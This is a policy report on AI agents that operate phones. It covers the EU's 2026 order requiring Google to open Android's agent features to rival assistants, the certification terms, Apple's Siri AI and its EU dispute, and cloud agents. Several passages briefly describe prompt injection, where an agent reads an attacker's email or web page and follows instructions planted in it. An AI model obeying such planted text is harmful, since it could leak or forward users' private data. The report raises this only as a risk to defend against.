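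The reply shows that a carefully limited agent needn't make encryption pointless. It doesn't answer her request for a way to opt out, because most of the limits depend on companies that Signal's users didn't choose to trust with their messages. The other people in a conversation haven't chosen the agent. The case for letting a developer refuse agents is therefore stronger for a private messaging app than for a shop protecting its advertising revenue.

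A refusal needn't rule out the flight errand, because Signal could keep agents off its screens and still declare a "send message" function.

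## July 2026: the EU orders Google to share Android's agent features

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give outside AI assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. The order covers 11 features, including the ones behind AppFunctions and Computer Control. Unless a court stops the order, people in the EU will be able to download another company's assistant by August 2027 and let it read and act in their apps on any brand of Android phone.

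In one of the Commission's examples, similar to the flight errand, a user's partner asks about a flight number in a message, and the assistant shows the user the number from their email app.

### Article 6(7) and the path to the order

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 EU law for very large platforms, called gatekeepers, that other companies have to go through to reach their customers. It lists duties that gatekeepers must follow from the start, whereas competition authorities normally have to prove that a company has done something wrong before they can make it change. The European Commission brought Android under the DMA in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024.

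Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other providers "effective interoperability" with the operating system's features, free of charge, so that their products can work properly with those features. The duty covers only the features that the gatekeeper's own services can use. For example, if Gemini can operate a food delivery app in the background, a rival assistant must be able to do so too. The article has one safety exception, which lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them.

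The article doesn't define what this means for a particular feature, but the Commission can do so through specification proceedings, which it must finish within six months. The Commission opened proceedings on Android on January 27, 2026, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. The next day, Google barred most phone agents in the Play Store from using accessibility services. The Commission published draft measures on April 27, took comments until May 13, and adopted the final version in July.

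The measures are legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that proceedings of this kind don't examine whether Google has broken the law and can't end in a fine. But if Google failed to carry out the measures, the Commission could open a separate case, in which fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

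### The 11 features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts the features into four groups. Google may require certification for five of them.

| Group | Feature | What an outside assistant gets | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Opens when the user presses, with information about the current screen | No |
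| | Wake words | Responds to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralized app data | Searches data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Makes suggestions without being asked, using the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| | Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Calls functions that apps declare | Yes |
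| | Screen automation | Operates apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| | System integration | Changes settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level models | Uses the AI models built into Android as Google's services do | No |
| | Its own on-device models | Installs and runs them on the same terms as Google's | No |
| | Background execution | Keeps working while the user does something else | No |

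Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12 features because it lists access to Google's own apps separately, while the Commission includes that access in structured integration.

The resources group matters for privacy as well as speed. An assistant that can run a model on the phone could use it to hide private parts of a screenshot before sending the screenshot to a server, as CAPED does.

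### What a rival assistant may see and hear

An outside assistant will have several ways to see the screen. The long press is the most limited, because the assistant gets the screen's contents only when the user calls it. Android's default assistant can already do this, but only one app can have that role. Under the order, Google can't require an app to be the default assistant to get access to any of the features.

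Context-aware intelligence goes much further. Google's own version, Magic Cue, offers suggestions without being asked when it detects that it could help. The Commission's examples for outside assistants include showing a booking number during a phone call and proposing a restaurant while the user is chatting with a friend. To propose the restaurant, an assistant must be reading the chat before anyone asks it for help. The user must consent first, but the friend presumably won't know that an assistant is reading the chat.

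Ambient data is a continuous stream from the phone's microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant could use it to recognize a sound or guide someone through an unfamiliar app. Android apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, or to capture the screen through MediaProjection. The order requires Google to give outside assistants this input under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as its own. Google therefore can't show a recording marker only for rivals' assistants.

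An assistant can also learn about the user without looking at the screen. Android has a central index called AppSearch, where apps can store data for quick searching. Scott Morton (2026) writes in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, that access to it is currently tied to the default-assistant role. Under the order, several assistants will be able to search this data if both the app and the user agree to share it. For the flight errand, an assistant could find the airline's confirmation without opening the inbox.

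### What it may do in apps

Structured integration gives outside assistants access to the functions that apps declare and Android now makes available through AppFunctions. The app's developer and the user decide which tasks to offer. The Commission also requires Google to include several of its own apps: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Structured integration could be the most private way to do the flight errand. If the user has Gmail and Google Messages, a rival assistant could search for the flight number and send it using only these functions, without opening the inbox or the list of conversations.

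Screen automation lets an assistant use apps that lack suitable functions. Android provides it through Computer Control. In the Commission's example, a user asks an assistant to buy everything on their shopping list. The assistant opens the list in the background, reads it, then opens the supermarket's app and orders each item.

The Commission mentions the app developer's agreement when describing functions and stored data, but only the user's consent for screen automation. If a messaging company declined to offer a "send message" function, assistants could therefore still operate its app through the screen. Gemini's arrangement has the same weakness from a developer's point of view, and the order would extend that arrangement to more companies. The order doesn't give developers the simple way to refuse that Signal has asked for.

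The order entitles rivals only to the access Gemini has, so they may also face the same limits. Computer Control works only with apps on Google's list, so an assistant as general as Coati would still need an accessibility service.

For each of the 11 features, Google must provide access on all makers' phones, document it, and let developers test it. It may not add unnecessary steps for users. When Google's own services get a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Phone makers can still preinstall an assistant and accept payment for making it the default. Gemini can therefore still come with the phone, while most rivals will have to persuade people to download their assistants.

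### Certification and the deadlines

The Commission considers five of the features sensitive enough that Google may limit them to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. The conditions must be objective and apply equally to all companies, and Google can't attach commercial terms. Both Google and independent organizations will be able to certify assistants.

The timetable is:

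- **February 1, 2027:** Google must publish draft terms for certification, so that the Commission and other companies can comment.
- **May 1, 2027:** Google must publish the final terms and begin accepting applications. Each applicant must get a decision within four weeks.
- **August 1, 2027:** Nearly all the features must be available, as part of Android 18.
- **August 1, 2028:** Users must be able to have wake words for several assistants active at once, as part of Android 19.

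A company that applies on the first day should therefore have an answer about two months before the main deadline. The April draft set most deadlines for January 1, 2027, so Google gained seven months.

According to Wolters Kluwer, a developer may have to show that its assistant has the advanced reasoning abilities to interpret what the user wants and act on it. The assistant may also have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks," which presumably include prompt injection. The developer may have to keep up with new weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for checking how well its assistant withstands them.

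An assistant that runs a small model entirely on the phone might struggle to show the advanced reasoning required, even though it might be safer for private data than a large model on a server. Products that aren't AI services can ask for access through a separate process, which might suit an automation app like Tasker.

Google can also suspend a certified assistant from the five features if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause users immediate harm.

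### The case for equal access

The Commission argues that an assistant installed by the user can't compete with Gemini when only Gemini can respond to a wake word, read the screen and tap buttons. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. Google can put Gemini on those phones and give it deep access to the operating system, and rivals can't make up for this by building a better model.

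Scott Morton's economic argument is that people generally carry one phone, so an assistant that doesn't work well on it has no other way to reach them. She compares this with web search, where Google paid Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. A US court found in 2024 that these deals had deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve their products. The same could happen with assistants, because a company whose assistant carries out millions of errands can learn from the ones that go wrong. In her view, authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search with little success, and it would be much easier to keep the market for assistants open than to reopen it later.

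This is a good argument for acting early, but it is partly a forecast. Scott Morton acknowledges that AI companies now compete vigorously, perhaps more than search engines did when Google signed its first exclusive deals. Gemini task automation is also still in beta. There is stronger evidence that rival assistants are at a disadvantage now than that Google will come to dominate. An assistant from the Play Store can't legitimately do what Gemini does in other companies' apps, however good its model is.

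Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's reply that Android is already open to other services. This is true for companies that can persuade a phone maker to build in their assistant, but other companies can't use the most useful features.

Scott Morton also expects the order to attract AI companies and investors to Europe, since they would be sure of reaching customers there. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary on the decision, however, predicts that new features would reach EU users late or never, because Google must offer each new function to rivals as soon as its own services have it. Google could even satisfy the demand for equality by taking away Gemini's special access in the EU and leaving it with the powers of an ordinary app, so that nobody there would have a capable agent. Google hasn't announced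 such a plan, but Apple has already held back its new version of Siri in the EU and blamed the DMA.

### What a consent screen can do

The Commission leaves users to decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. In its May response to the draft, Apple (2026) argued that people can't make these decisions well enough for consent to protect them. Apple notes that the measures don't bind it. But Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone's operating system, and Apple argued that a similar order for the iPhone would be unlawful.

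According to Apple, relying on consent assumes that people can understand permissions that last indefinitely, cover the whole phone and interact with one another across several apps. Someone might let an assistant see their screen to translate menus on holiday, and months later the same permission could let it see a medical result. The permission dialog could not have listed everything that would later appear on the screen.

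Asking for consent did not stop the FluBot malware, whose victims switched on the accessibility service despite a warning. Consent doesn't protect against prompt injection either, because a user may choose a legitimate assistant that later reads an attacker's email and follows the instructions in it.

Apple adds that the GDPR introduced several legal grounds for using personal data so that companies wouldn't rely too much on consent. In fact, the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced already had several grounds. But Apple is right that companies shouldn't rely too much on consent, especially when the screen shows messages from friends and colleagues, since the user can't consent for them.

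Scott Morton worries about the opposite problem, that Google could impose too many permissions and warnings on rivals' services. Platforms have used this tactic to defeat earlier attempts to open them up, and she cites Google's treatment of rival app stores as an example. She therefore approves of the rule requiring the same amount and design of user consent for rivals as for Google's own services.

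She and Apple could both be right. A warning can fail to stop someone whom a scammer is coaching over the phone, yet still scare off a customer comparing two respectable assistants. Requiring the same dialog for Gemini deals with the second problem, because Google would also lose customers if it exaggerated the danger, but it doesn't make the warning any more effective against scams.

The July decision addresses the first problem mainly through certification, which lets Google check an assistant in advance and suspend it later for the five restricted features. This makes part of Apple's criticism of the draft out of date. Apple complained that the draft left user consent as the system's only protection, prevented effective vetting, and gave Google no way to exclude a company it knew was misbehaving. Apple may have overstated the problem even in May, since Scott Morton read the same draft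 as allowing Google to set eligibility criteria.

The objection still applies to the features outside the certification scheme. Going by the Commission's list, Google may require certification before an assistant can turn off Bluetooth, but not before it can receive a live feed from the microphone, camera and screen. This may be because ordinary Android apps can already request most of this input, but an assistant that is always present would have far more occasions to use it than a video-calling app. Google can still take measures that are strictly necessary to protect the system, and the GDPR still applies, but neither is as clear a check as certification.

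A phone detects wake words with a small sound model on a low-power chip, which wakes the rest of the phone when the model finds a match. Apple objected that the draft let the outside developer decide whether a match was genuine, and let the app keep recording until the user ended the conversation. If the model mistook a word on the television for the wake word, the assistant could record a private conversation. Apple wants the operating system to control when recording stops. The final decision still lets outside assistants use wake words, and Google can't require certification for them.

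### Apple's proposal for a system agent

Apple also offered an alternative in which an outside assistant would pass each request to a trusted agent built into the operating system, instead of reading the screen and pressing buttons itself. The system agent would check that the action matched what the user had asked for, carry it out, and protect the user from malicious or accidental harm.

For the flight errand, a rival assistant would work out what the user wanted and ask the system agent to find the flight number and send it to their partner. The system agent would open the email and the conversation, and the rival might learn only that the message had been sent. Apple argues that the operating system should enforce such limits because it can control what reaches each app, capture the screen in a process that no app can access, and leave out sensitive screens.

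This would protect privacy much better than sending every screenshot to the rival's server, and it would work like a declared function even in apps that declare none.

The proposal is less attractive for competition. Apple writes that developers could still compete on the quality of their AI. But the system agent would choose the taps, and much of the difference in quality between models lies in how well they do this, as the wide gaps in iOSWorld showed. If the system agent failed at a task, a rival with a better model couldn't take over. The owner of the operating system might also learn what people were asking its competitors to do, unless the agent ran entirely on the phone.

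Like any other agent, the system agent would need protection from instructions planted in the emails and web pages it reads. Putting one well-tested agent in charge might still be safer than trusting many, but a flaw in it would affect every assistant on the phone.

The Commission hasn't prescribed an exact technical design, so Google could propose something like this. But it would be hard to defend as equal access unless Gemini had to go through the same agent.

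### How much of Google's security case remains

Google opposed the measures from the start. In April, one of its competition lawyers told Reuters that the draft was an "unwarranted intervention" that would force Google to open sensitive hardware, according to Beebom's *EU could soon force Google to share its most powerful Android AI*. After the final decision, Google said it had repeatedly offered ways to meet the law's aims while protecting users, and said the Commission had discounted extensive evidence of harm.

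The best argument for Google's position is that no downloaded app can use Computer Control today, and from August 2027 some will be able to. Even if every certified company is honest, each one that receives screenshots adds a place where private data can leak, and each agent adds a program that might follow a planted instruction. A careless new company could do serious damage before anyone suspended it.

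But this supports testing agents as much as keeping them out, and certification could include attacks like those in *Not an A11y*. The scheme lets Google demand proof of security for screen automation, which is hard to reconcile with the company's complaint that outside apps would get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now do. The published trials also don't show that Gemini resists such attacks better than its rivals, because the researchers tested open-source agents.

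Phone makers, too, choose an assistant partly for commercial reasons, so they may reject a company's product however safe it is.

Several legal objections don't depend on how safe the assistants are, and the July changes don't resolve them. ITIF, a US technology policy institute, argues in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that AI services are a separate market from the operating system that the Commission designated. This argument looks weak given the wording of Article 6(7), which exists to help providers of other services that depend on an operating system.

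Apple's version of the argument is narrower and harder to answer. Apple argues that the article covers only existing features that the gatekeeper uses for its own separate services, and that the Commission can't require new functions or support for uses that the gatekeeper doesn't pursue itself. Apple also objects that Google would have to share technology that cost billions of dollars to develop, without payment or regard for its intellectual property. The article does say "free of charge," but the courts would have to decide how far that extends to AI models.

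### Does certification give control back to Google?

Google and Apple consider the order too open, but the Wolters Kluwer commentary argues that the final version lets Google keep one of its restrictions on access. The five restricted features include most of what an assistant needs to understand the user's situation and act on it. A rival with every other feature may still be unable to match Gemini until it has a certificate.

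Google approves the independent organizations that can issue certificates, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. The conditions are hard to check from outside. Anyone can test whether an app has a certain permission, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an agent is "adequately hardened." The decision also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be for Google to suspend a rival. The commentary compares this power to Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, which has blocked harmless apps by mistake.

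According to the commentary, this is especially surprising because the Commission took a much firmer line with Apple in its March 2025 decision on how other companies' devices connect to iPhones. The Commission said then that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that Apple couldn't justify restrictions merely on the grounds that other companies weren't Apple and so couldn't be trusted. Yet several of the conditions for AI assistants in effect depend on whether Google can trust the developer.

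The most likely explanation, which the commentary also considers, is that the Commission sees agents as riskier than connected devices. They do seem riskier, since an agent that can operate any app on Google's list might order the wrong goods or send a private photo to the wrong person, which a faulty pair of headphones can't do. Some check before agents get access is justified, but it doesn't follow that the company with the most to lose from competition should oversee it.

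The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final decision requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Rivals will therefore find it harder to spot a problem early and complain.

The Commission also replaced some requirements to provide a specific programming interface with requirements to achieve a result. For example, the draft required Google to create or open an interface through which developers could add their sound models for wake words. The final version requires only that developers be able to add one. This lets Google choose a better design, but the Commission may have to run its own comparisons to find out whether a rival's wake word works as well as "Hey Google."

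How serious these complaints are will depend heavily on the terms Google publishes in February 2027. A public set of attack tests with a fixed pass mark would make it hard for Google to favor Gemini. If the terms merely repeat phrases like "adequately hardened," Google could reject a rival without giving a reason others could verify. The four-week limit prevents Google from delaying an application indefinitely, but Google could still refuse it.

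### Google's appeal

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland challenged the order at the EU's General Court on September 28, 2026. Google announced the challenge the next day, along with one against a separate order to share search data. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the Android case as T-639/26 and reports that the companies want the court to annul the order in full or in part.

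Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android," according to The News International's *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026). The Commission answered that both sets of measures have robust safeguards. Google's warning of "irreversible harm" to privacy, which many headlines repeated, was about the search data (Sood, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, 2026). The search order requires Google to hand over data itself, whereas the Android order lets users choose whether to give an assistant access.

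Under the EU treaties, the Commission's order stays in force during Google's appeal unless the court suspends it. Google has asked for a suspension in the search case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), which doesn't mention a similar request for Android. At the start of December, Digital Policy Alert still listed the Android case as under appeal and recorded no ruling.

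Google therefore has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines. The court may well not rule before August 2027, and by then rival assistants could already be working on people's phones. If Google then won, their developers could lose the access their products depend on, so some may hesitate to invest until the case is over.

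## Autumn 2026: Apple's route for Siri, and rival agents that run in the cloud

Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. The main addition was Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can find information in other companies' apps and act in them. Siri AI does this through App Intents, the framework developers use to declare their apps' actions and content, so it can do only what each app's developer has provided.

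Other companies' assistants can't use the framework this way. Two of the newest, Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse, run on remote computers and reach the user's email, shops and other services over the internet.

### What an app declares

The framework describes an app's content as entities, such as an email, a calendar event or a photo. According to *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a session from Apple's June 2026 developer conference, an entity defines what the item is, how to identify it, and which of its properties matter, such as a title or a date.

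Developers can add their apps' entities to the phone's semantic index, which lets Siri search by meaning. In Apple's example, a request for messages about movies also finds messages that mention only a film's title. If data is too large to index, changes too often or exists only on a server, Siri can pass the user's words to the app, which does its own search, but Siri can't match that data by meaning.

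Actions are the app intents themselves. The developer describes what an action does, lists the information it needs and writes the code that performs it. Any such action appears in Shortcuts and in Spotlight, the iPhone's search feature. But Apple engineers explained in June that for Siri AI, the action also had to follow an app schema, a template that Apple has designed for a common task.

Apple groups the schemas into domains, such as mail, photos and messages. To offer a "send message" action, a messaging app's developer connects the recipient and text in the schema of that name to the app's existing sending code. Xcode won't build the app until the developer also adopts the schema for drafting a message, because Siri needs a draft if it has to check the wording with the user.

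### The flight errand through Siri

Apple's session mentions an errand much like this one, in which the presenter asks Siri to text his wife her plane ticket. If the email and messaging apps have both declared what Siri needs, sending a flight number would go roughly like this:

1. Siri's language model interprets the request and searches the semantic index for the flight.
2. It finds the airline's email, which the email app has indexed, and takes the flight number from it.
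3. It matches the partner's name to a contact entity in the messaging app.
4. It calls the messaging app's "send message" action with that contact and the flight number.
5. The messaging app's own code sends the message and returns it to Siri as a new entity.

In Apple's demonstration of the last three steps, Siri sent a message without opening the app.

The first app can hand over a whole item, such as the ticket itself, only if its developer also defines a version of it that other apps understand. The second app then matches the item to one it already has or creates a new one. Both developers therefore take part, much as in Android's multi-party consent.

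The user may have to agree too. In an early-July test version, Siri asked for permission before getting an electric car's remaining battery charge from the Tessie app, according to 9to5Mac's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*. Siri couldn't get it from Tesla's official app.

This route avoids taking a series of screenshots of the user's inbox. But the index covers far more than a single task requires, including what friends and colleagues have written. Apple processes requests partly on the phone and partly on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which it says extend the iPhone's privacy protections to the cloud.

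### When an app declares nothing

How well Siri interprets the screen also depends on developers, who can link what an app displays to the app's entities. These can be one main item, such as an open document, or several, such as the messages in a conversation. When the user then says "forward the last one," Siri can identify which message they mean and what it can do with it.

iOS 27 has a more general way to read the screen as well. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a long review for the site MacStories, lists new Shortcuts actions named "Get What's On Screen" and "Get Selected Text." But reading a screen doesn't let Siri press anything on it. If a developer has declared no suitable action, Siri can't do what Coati or Gemini's task automation does and work through the app's buttons.

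In June, even developers who wanted their apps to work with Siri could find that Apple didn't support their content. One complained in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* that trails, the main content of a hiking app, matched none of Apple's domains, so users couldn't ask Siri to compare routes and the developer could do nothing to enable it.

Apple's engineers suggested partial solutions for such apps. With a general search schema, someone can ask Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app, for example, but Siri only opens the app's search, and the person must continue from there. Another schema opens a particular item. Developers can also attach a fixed phrase to an action, which works if users remember it.

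For developers who don't want agents in their apps, this design is much better than screen automation because they can refuse by declaring nothing. ByteDance, by contrast, treats a developer's silence as permission. Users lose out when the developers of their favorite apps never get around to declaring anything.

### What iOS 27.3 opens to developers

On November 3, Apple removed the requirement to use its templates, at least for testing. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's announcement of a developer preview in the iOS 27.3 beta. Any app can now offer Siri AI custom actions, such as checking a delivery, booking a table or placing an order. Siri can also find any entity in the semantic index, not just those that fit a schema, so it should now be able to find the hiking app's trails.

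The preview also introduced skills, which are instructions that teach Siri how to combine several actions. Developers write them in Markdown, a simple text format. Viticci examined the beta's code and found that Siri starts with only each skill's name and description, then loads the full instructions when it needs them. Apple included three skills of its own, including one for selecting and editing text in the Notes app. At Apple's question session in June, a developer had asked why the company was using fixed schemas instead of Markdown skills, so Apple changed its approach quickly.

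Users will often be able to leave out the app's name. If a ride-sharing app is showing a trip in progress, for instance, "change the ride address" is enough.

The preview has several limits:

- **Availability.** Developers can test their integrations internally now, but they can't submit them to the App Store until spring, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*.
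- **Region.** Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU, and Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) rules out testing by EU developers on iOS 27 too.
- **Number of actions.** TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026) mentions a cap of about 40 actions per app. This is an AI-generated summary of a podcast, though a person reviewed it, so the figure is less certain than the other limits.
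- **Use.** Apple says it will limit how much people can use Siri AI and other features. Someone who reaches a limit will have to wait, and more access will cost money. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) describes the limit on Siri AI as daily.

App intents normally have 30 seconds to finish, but Cassinelli, who writes about Shortcuts, notes that iOS 27 adds a type that can run longer while it shows its progress. According to TWiT's summary, destructive actions always require the user's confirmation.

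### No rival can call the same actions

Apple offers no way for one company's app to call another's intents, so someone at the June session asked Apple's engineers whether an app could direct other apps itself. The engineers didn't offer a way to do this and instead pointed to a "system orchestrator" that runs actions from many apps. They said that an app's indexed content goes "to the system and to the system alone."

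So ChatGPT's iPhone app can declare actions for Siri to use, but it can't call a messaging app's "send message" action or search the semantic index. The November preview let more apps work with Siri, but it didn't give other assistants access to those apps. Apple chose a format for skills that other companies' agents also use, and the developer Steve Troughton-Smith expects agents such as Claude or Codex to be able to follow the same files. But the instructions are of limited use to an agent that can't run the actions they describe.

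Google's AppFunctions is also restricted, but an Android phone maker can in principle preload another company's assistant and give it access. No one but Apple makes iPhones, so a rival assistant could get similar access there only from Apple.

Viticci considers Siri's access its main strength. He found its underlying models "subpar" compared with the competition, and he can't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. But Siri is built into the phone, has a lot of information about the phone's owner and can act in the apps they use every day, and he thinks no other company can match that. He also asks whether Siri is passable only because of integrations that other models can't use. Giving a stronger model the same access would test this directly, but Apple doesn't allow it.

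### Why iPhones in the EU don't have Siri AI

Apple announced in June that it would leave Siri AI out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Macs and Apple's Vision headsets there have Siri AI, but Apple Watches don't, because they rely on a paired iPhone.

The dispute is about Article 6(7), the interoperability duty that is also behind the July order to Google. Apple argued that the regulators' "extreme interpretation" would require it to let any assistant read users' private data and control their apps as soon as Siri AI launched, without essential protections. It proposed the Trusted System Agent, the intermediary it also recommended for Android. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU right away and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

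The Commission disputes this account. In the Associated Press story *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only," because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products. He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He said the Commission couldn't grant it, just as a police officer can't exempt a driver from the speed limit.

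These accounts are mostly compatible. The law doesn't forbid Siri AI, but launching it would oblige Apple to share the features it uses, and Apple would rather not launch than share them immediately. The disagreement is over the 18 months. Under Apple's plan, EU users would have had Siri AI much sooner, and the intermediary might have protected them from careless or malicious assistants. The plan would also have given Siri a long head start over rival assistants.

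Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds the security argument a little hollow, because Apple is offering Siri AI on European Macs, where other companies' software already has much more freedom. That suggests Apple can accept the risk when it has to, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and Apple has always kept the iPhone more closed than the Mac. The commentary also cites an interview in which Apple's Greg Joswiak warned that an outside company could read all of someone's messages, delete their photos and act in their apps without their knowledge. Much of that depends on what the user agrees to, but the semantic index would be a valuable target.

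Talks haven't settled the matter. Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on June 30, but Siri AI was still unavailable on EU iPhones when *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the call. In August the Commission published a page of questions and answers that gives a rather different account from Apple's, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026).

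European developers can sell apps to Siri AI users abroad but can't try the feature on an iPhone at home. In August, one asked on Apple's forum for a supported way to test it (Noel133708, *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*). An Apple engineer answered with a link to the form for interoperability requests.

### Agents on remote computers

Claude Duet avoids the phone's sandbox by running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data center, so it keeps working even if the user turns off their phone. *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026), a guide from November, describes the Duet app as mainly a place to assign tasks, follow their progress and approve sensitive steps, such as sending a message or signing a document.

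Duet gets its information from services the user connects, including Gmail, Slack and the business tools Salesforce and HubSpot. It can monitor them continuously, prepare a daily briefing, track invoices and flights, and draft emails. For the flight errand, it could search Gmail for the confirmation, then ask before sending the number to the user's partner. Grush writes that it can also interact with WhatsApp.

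Duet can do some things on the phone, such as enter a destination in Google Maps or record data in Health Connect, Android's shared store for health information, but it can't change the phone's settings. It comes with Anthropic's subscriptions, which start at about $20 a month, though subscribers have to join a waitlist. Grush recommends it mostly to business owners and managers.

Meta's Muse also runs entirely on its own virtual machine and uses a model named Muse Spark. Grush found it easier to set up than some of the others because a "cheerful yet somewhat creepy" mascot guides new users.

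Google also has a cloud agent, Gemini Spark, which works with Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Drive, and with a growing number of outside services such as Dropbox and GitHub. Google can pair it with the Gemini features built into Android, which read notifications, emails and screenshots. For example, Gemini can bring up a user's ticket when they walk into a concert hall. Anthropic and Meta can build cloud agents, but their apps don't have the access to the phone that these built-in features require.

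### A cloud agent compared with an agent on the phone

As the table shows, a cloud agent and one that operates apps through the phone's screen, such as Coati, differ in more than where they run.

| | Agent that operates the phone's screen | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Whatever the open apps display, and sometimes notifications | Whatever the connected accounts allow, including old data |
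| How it gets into accounts | Uses apps where the user has already signed in | Needs its own access to each account |
| Where the data goes | Usually to the AI model's server, though a small model can run on the phone | Always to remote servers |
| When it can work | While the phone is on, and often only while it is unlocked | At any time |
| What it can't reach | Apps that hide their screens or block agents | Data kept only on the phone, and services that refuse agents |
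| Whose permission it needs, besides the user's | Mainly that of the operating system's owner | Mainly that of each online service |

A cloud agent doesn't see the previews and notifications that a screenshot picks up by accident. But connecting an email account often gives an agent access to the whole mailbox, including years of old messages, until the user disconnects it. While looking for a flight number, an agent on the phone might see a dozen unrelated emails, whereas a cloud agent could retrieve only the right one or search everything. The user can't watch the cloud agent do this on a screen, so they have to trust the company.

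Cloud agents also sign in differently. An agent on the phone can open the email app, where the user is already logged in. For a cloud agent, the service usually issues a token, a digital key that gives access to the account without revealing the password and that the user can later cancel. If a website doesn't issue tokens, someone has to log in on the remote machine, and an attacker who took over that machine could use the open session to access the user's account.

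Keeping the agent off the phone limits some kinds of damage. A hidden instruction in an email can't make the agent change the phone's settings or open a banking app. It could still make the agent forward other emails, though Duet's confirmation before sending should help if a fixed rule triggers it.

Online services can also refuse a cloud agent more easily than an app can refuse an agent on the phone, because they decide whether to issue tokens and can often recognize visits from a data center. According to Grush, Walmart welcomes agents through its Walmart Agent Gateway, and Duet works well there, but Amazon has made clear that it isn't interested in doing the same. Someone who asks Duet to buy detergent can therefore get it from Walmart but not from Amazon, even if Amazon's price is lower.

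For rivals of Apple and Google, the cloud is still the more practical choice. Agents that run there aren't bound by the rules on accessibility services and App Intents, and they suit errands that involve email, calendars and websites. They need permission from many companies instead of two, but each refusal rules out only one service. They can't help much with apps that have no website or that, like Signal, keep messages on the phone.

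### ChatGPT's unreleased Android features

OpenAI may be planning to give ChatGPT more access to the phone. On November 27, *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) described unfinished features in the code of version 1.2026.328 of the Android app. OpenAI hasn't released them and may never do so.

ChatGPT can already be an Android phone's default assistant, but so far it mostly answers questions. Its code contains text for permission requests that would let it look up contacts, read recent calls, place calls, and read and send text messages. It could also pause or skip music through Android's notification access. An instruction tells the model to read "what is currently visible on this Android phone's screen," and to do so again for every new question.

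The app would ask the user to turn on "Use screen and app data." This wording suggests that ChatGPT would read the screen through the default-assistant role. The published text doesn't mention pressing buttons in other apps. If OpenAI released the features in this form, ChatGPT could read a flight number from an email the user had opened and text it to the user's partner, but it couldn't find the email by tapping through the inbox.

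Mehta and AssembleDebug also found references to Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. One setting suggests that users might be able to make a Dot their phone's assistant, and another suggests that a Dot might work while the phone is locked. It is unclear how much of the phone a Dot could control.

### ARTEMIS, for developers

Google lets rival agents operate an Android phone's apps, but not in a form that suits most consumers. Ying and colleagues tested its open-source project ARTEMIS as an agent in its own right, but other agents can also work through it. Claude, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source agent OpenClaw can use it to control a real phone and carry out a series of actions, according to Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside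 tools.

ARTEMIS is best suited to developers, researchers and enthusiasts, who can set up such a tool and have a phone to spare for it. A developer might ask Codex to write an app and then test it on a phone. Apple's Xcode tools for coding agents serve a similar purpose. In both cases the company lets developers use outside agents but reserves the convenient route for its own assistant. The EU's order should change that for Android in Europe by August 2027.

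### A reported store for agents

Apple may eventually make more room for other companies' agents. It has discussed an App Store for agents, according to a report by the journalist Mark Gurman that Levytam (2026) relayed on December 6 in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents*. Someone who downloaded an iPhone app could automatically get a companion agent.

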